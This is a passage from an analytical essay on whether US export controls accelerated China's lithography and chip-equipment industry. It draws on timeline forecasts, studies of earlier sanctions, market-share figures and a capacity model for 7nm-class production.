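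| UBS, in TrendForce | High-volume production of machines by 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | 7nm chips at commercial scale by 2032–2038 | Chips at commercial scale in the late 2030s |

Low and colleagues based their dates on how long ASML and its rivals took. For example, 30 years passed between Nikon's delivery of the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's commercial 7nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. This simple method may be too pessimistic, because Chinese engineers know which approaches worked and can take ASML's machines apart. The forecast also predates the news of Aishengna's production. But the forecast is for chips made in quantity, which is what matters for capacity, while UBS's earlier dates are for making the machines.

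### What studies of earlier controls found

The best statistical evidence that export controls can encourage innovation concerns a 2007 US rule that required licences for certain goods if the Chinese buyer might put them to military use. The draft rule covered 77 types of product, but the government dropped 18 after a review, chiefly because they had less military value, American firms exported a lot of them, or China could buy them elsewhere. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. It followed both groups until 2013 and allowed for permanent differences between firms and for yearly changes in each county.

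Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group, and total imports of those products fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected firms then increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

The study also looked at Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, the firms most like today's toolmakers. Their patent applications in related technologies rose by 361%, an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm a year from a starting point of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, so a company that won customers after 2007 because it had innovated would count as an existing supplier. This could exaggerate the effect.

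Customs records identify the importers more reliably, but not all the results based on them held up in further checks. When Liu and colleagues compared only firms with similar size, growth and research records, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in research spending did not. When they gave more weight to comparison firms whose earlier trends resembled those of the affected firms, the increase in research spending was significant but the increase in total patents was not, probably because this method could use far fewer firms. The increase in patents related to the controlled products was significant in both checks. The reasons for dropping the 18 products may also have made the comparison group different from the start.

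The 2007 rule is a fair guide to whether Chinese firms respond to lost imports, but a poor one to how much advanced equipment they can produce. The controlled goods included semiconductors, but most had little in common with a lithography scanner, and filing a patent application is much easier than building a machine that runs reliably in a factory. The 2022 controls also stopped American engineers and component makers from helping Chinese toolmakers, which makes innovation harder. But today's toolmakers have a far larger market to win and more state funding, so their response could be stronger than it was to the 2007 rule.

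*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), a study of more recent sanctions, found that being put on the US Entity List had no significant effect on a company's research spending in the first year. The study used data from 2015 to 2022 on manufacturing and technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. It matched each company on the Entity List with one that was not on the list but had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. The sanctioned companies' total assets fell by about 6%, although that result disappeared under a second method, and their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

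Those results suggest why some earlier studies had found a positive effect. Those studies measured research spending as a share of assets, a ratio that rises when assets shrink. If a company keeps spending 6 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its measured research intensity rises from 6% to 6.4%.

The findings of Liu and colleagues are compatible with those of Hayakawa and Yang. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies for only a year or so after listing, and their data end within months of the 2022 controls. They also studied the sanctioned companies rather than the Chinese suppliers that might replace American ones. Their results do show that a sanctioned company doesn't automatically spend more on research, even when it receives larger subsidies.

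### What Beijing was already trying to do

China had sought self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2006, and from 2014 it backed the policy with much larger funds. Its 2015 roadmap aimed to make immersion DUV machines at home before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Those dates help test whether the controls sped up lithography. China missed the first target, since its immersion scanners were still in trials in 2026, and few outside forecasters expect it to meet the second. Official targets are often too optimistic, but there is no sign that the controls put lithography ahead of the earlier plan.

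Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers shows a similar pattern. According to CSIS, it grew very quickly from 2015, and growth slowed slightly after 2021. Growth may have slowed because these firms were already spending about as much as they could use well, or because customers were stockpiling foreign machines and needed fewer Chinese ones. The figures exclude SMEE and Huawei's equipment businesses, whose spending may have grown faster.

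Sales provide stronger evidence that the controls sped up China's toolmaking. Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market in 2021, after seven years of heavy subsidies, but 35% in 2025. If their share would otherwise have stayed at 15%, the controls could account for up to 20 percentage points. The true number is probably lower, because Chinese machines were improving anyway and some of the change reflects the end of stockpiling of foreign machines. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment without export controls, although chipmaking equipment is much more complex.

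The threat of controls had an effect before the controls themselves did. CSIS reports that in 2019, when no significant US export controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its factories. The US had banned sales to ZTE the year before, which showed that a Chinese company could lose its American suppliers. Measuring the effect only from October 2022 would therefore miss part of it, and easing the rules now might not persuade Chinese factories to rely on American suppliers again.

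### When China would come out ahead

The controls produce a net gain for China only if they lead it to install more machines in total than it otherwise would. That could happen if fear of further restrictions made Beijing spend much more on factories, or if Chinese machines became much cheaper than foreign ones. A gain is also more likely if the alternative to today's controls was a sudden embargo later, because China would have faced that embargo with a weaker equipment industry.

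A simple model gives a sense of the quantities. Assume that, without controls, China would have added 15,000 wafers a month of 7nm-class capacity every year after 2025. In the small-gap case, the controls left it with 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 instead of 60,000. In the large-gap case, they left it with 20,000 instead of 100,000, roughly what TSMC built at 7nm. Assume too that the gap stays the same until Chinese machines are good enough for 7nm production. To draw level by the end of 2035, China would then need:

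yearly additions = 15,000 + (gap ÷ years left)

The table also converts monthly wafer output into the number of scanners needed. Assuming 60 passes per wafer, as before, one of ASML's older scanners can support about 1,650 wafers a month. The calculation uses half that figure, 825, for a Chinese scanner.

| Chinese machines ready at the end of | Small gap: wafers a month to add each year | Small gap: scanners a year | Large gap: wafers a month to add each year | Large gap: scanners a year |
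|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (UBS's early date) | 17,000 | 21 | 26,000 | 32 |
| 2031 (UBS's late date) | 19,000 | 23 | 35,000 | 42 |
| 2032 (Low and colleagues' early date) | 20,000 | 24 | 42,000 | 51 |

The 20 scanners Aishengna plans for 2027 would roughly cover a small gap. But all 20 would have to work at 7nm and go to advanced logic, and Aishengna also has memory and mature-chip customers. SMIC's spare ASML scanners would at first reduce the need for Chinese scanners. A ban on servicing ASML's machines would increase it, because replacing the scanners used to make 45,000 wafers a month would take about 55 Chinese ones. Adding 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, as China reportedly aims to do, would take about 600.

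The first constraint may be etching, deposition and inspection machines, which SMIC reportedly lacked, rather than scanners. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition, so they could help add advanced capacity well before a Chinese scanner is ready. They also seem large enough to supply the equipment. Adding capacity for 26,000 wafers a month each year would take roughly $5–8 billion of equipment, based on SMIC South's budget and allowing up to 50% more for 7nm. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese factories to spend $60.7 billion on equipment in 2028, and a 35% share for Chinese toolmakers would be $21 billion. Making machines that perform at 7nm is harder, especially for inspection, where Chinese firms have a quarter of the market.

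Even after catching up in monthly capacity, China would still have made fewer chips in total. In the large-gap case with machines ready at the end of 2028, it would fall about 6 million wafers short between 2026 and 2035. If it kept expanding at the same faster rate, it would not make up that shortfall until about 2045.

All of these figures are for 7nm-class chips. If Chris Miller is right that SMIC would have bought many EUV scanners without the controls, China would also have had large capacity at finer nodes, which no number of immersion scanners could fully replace. For a net gain at those nodes, China would need to produce its own EUV machines in volume, which Low and colleagues expect no earlier than the late 2030s.
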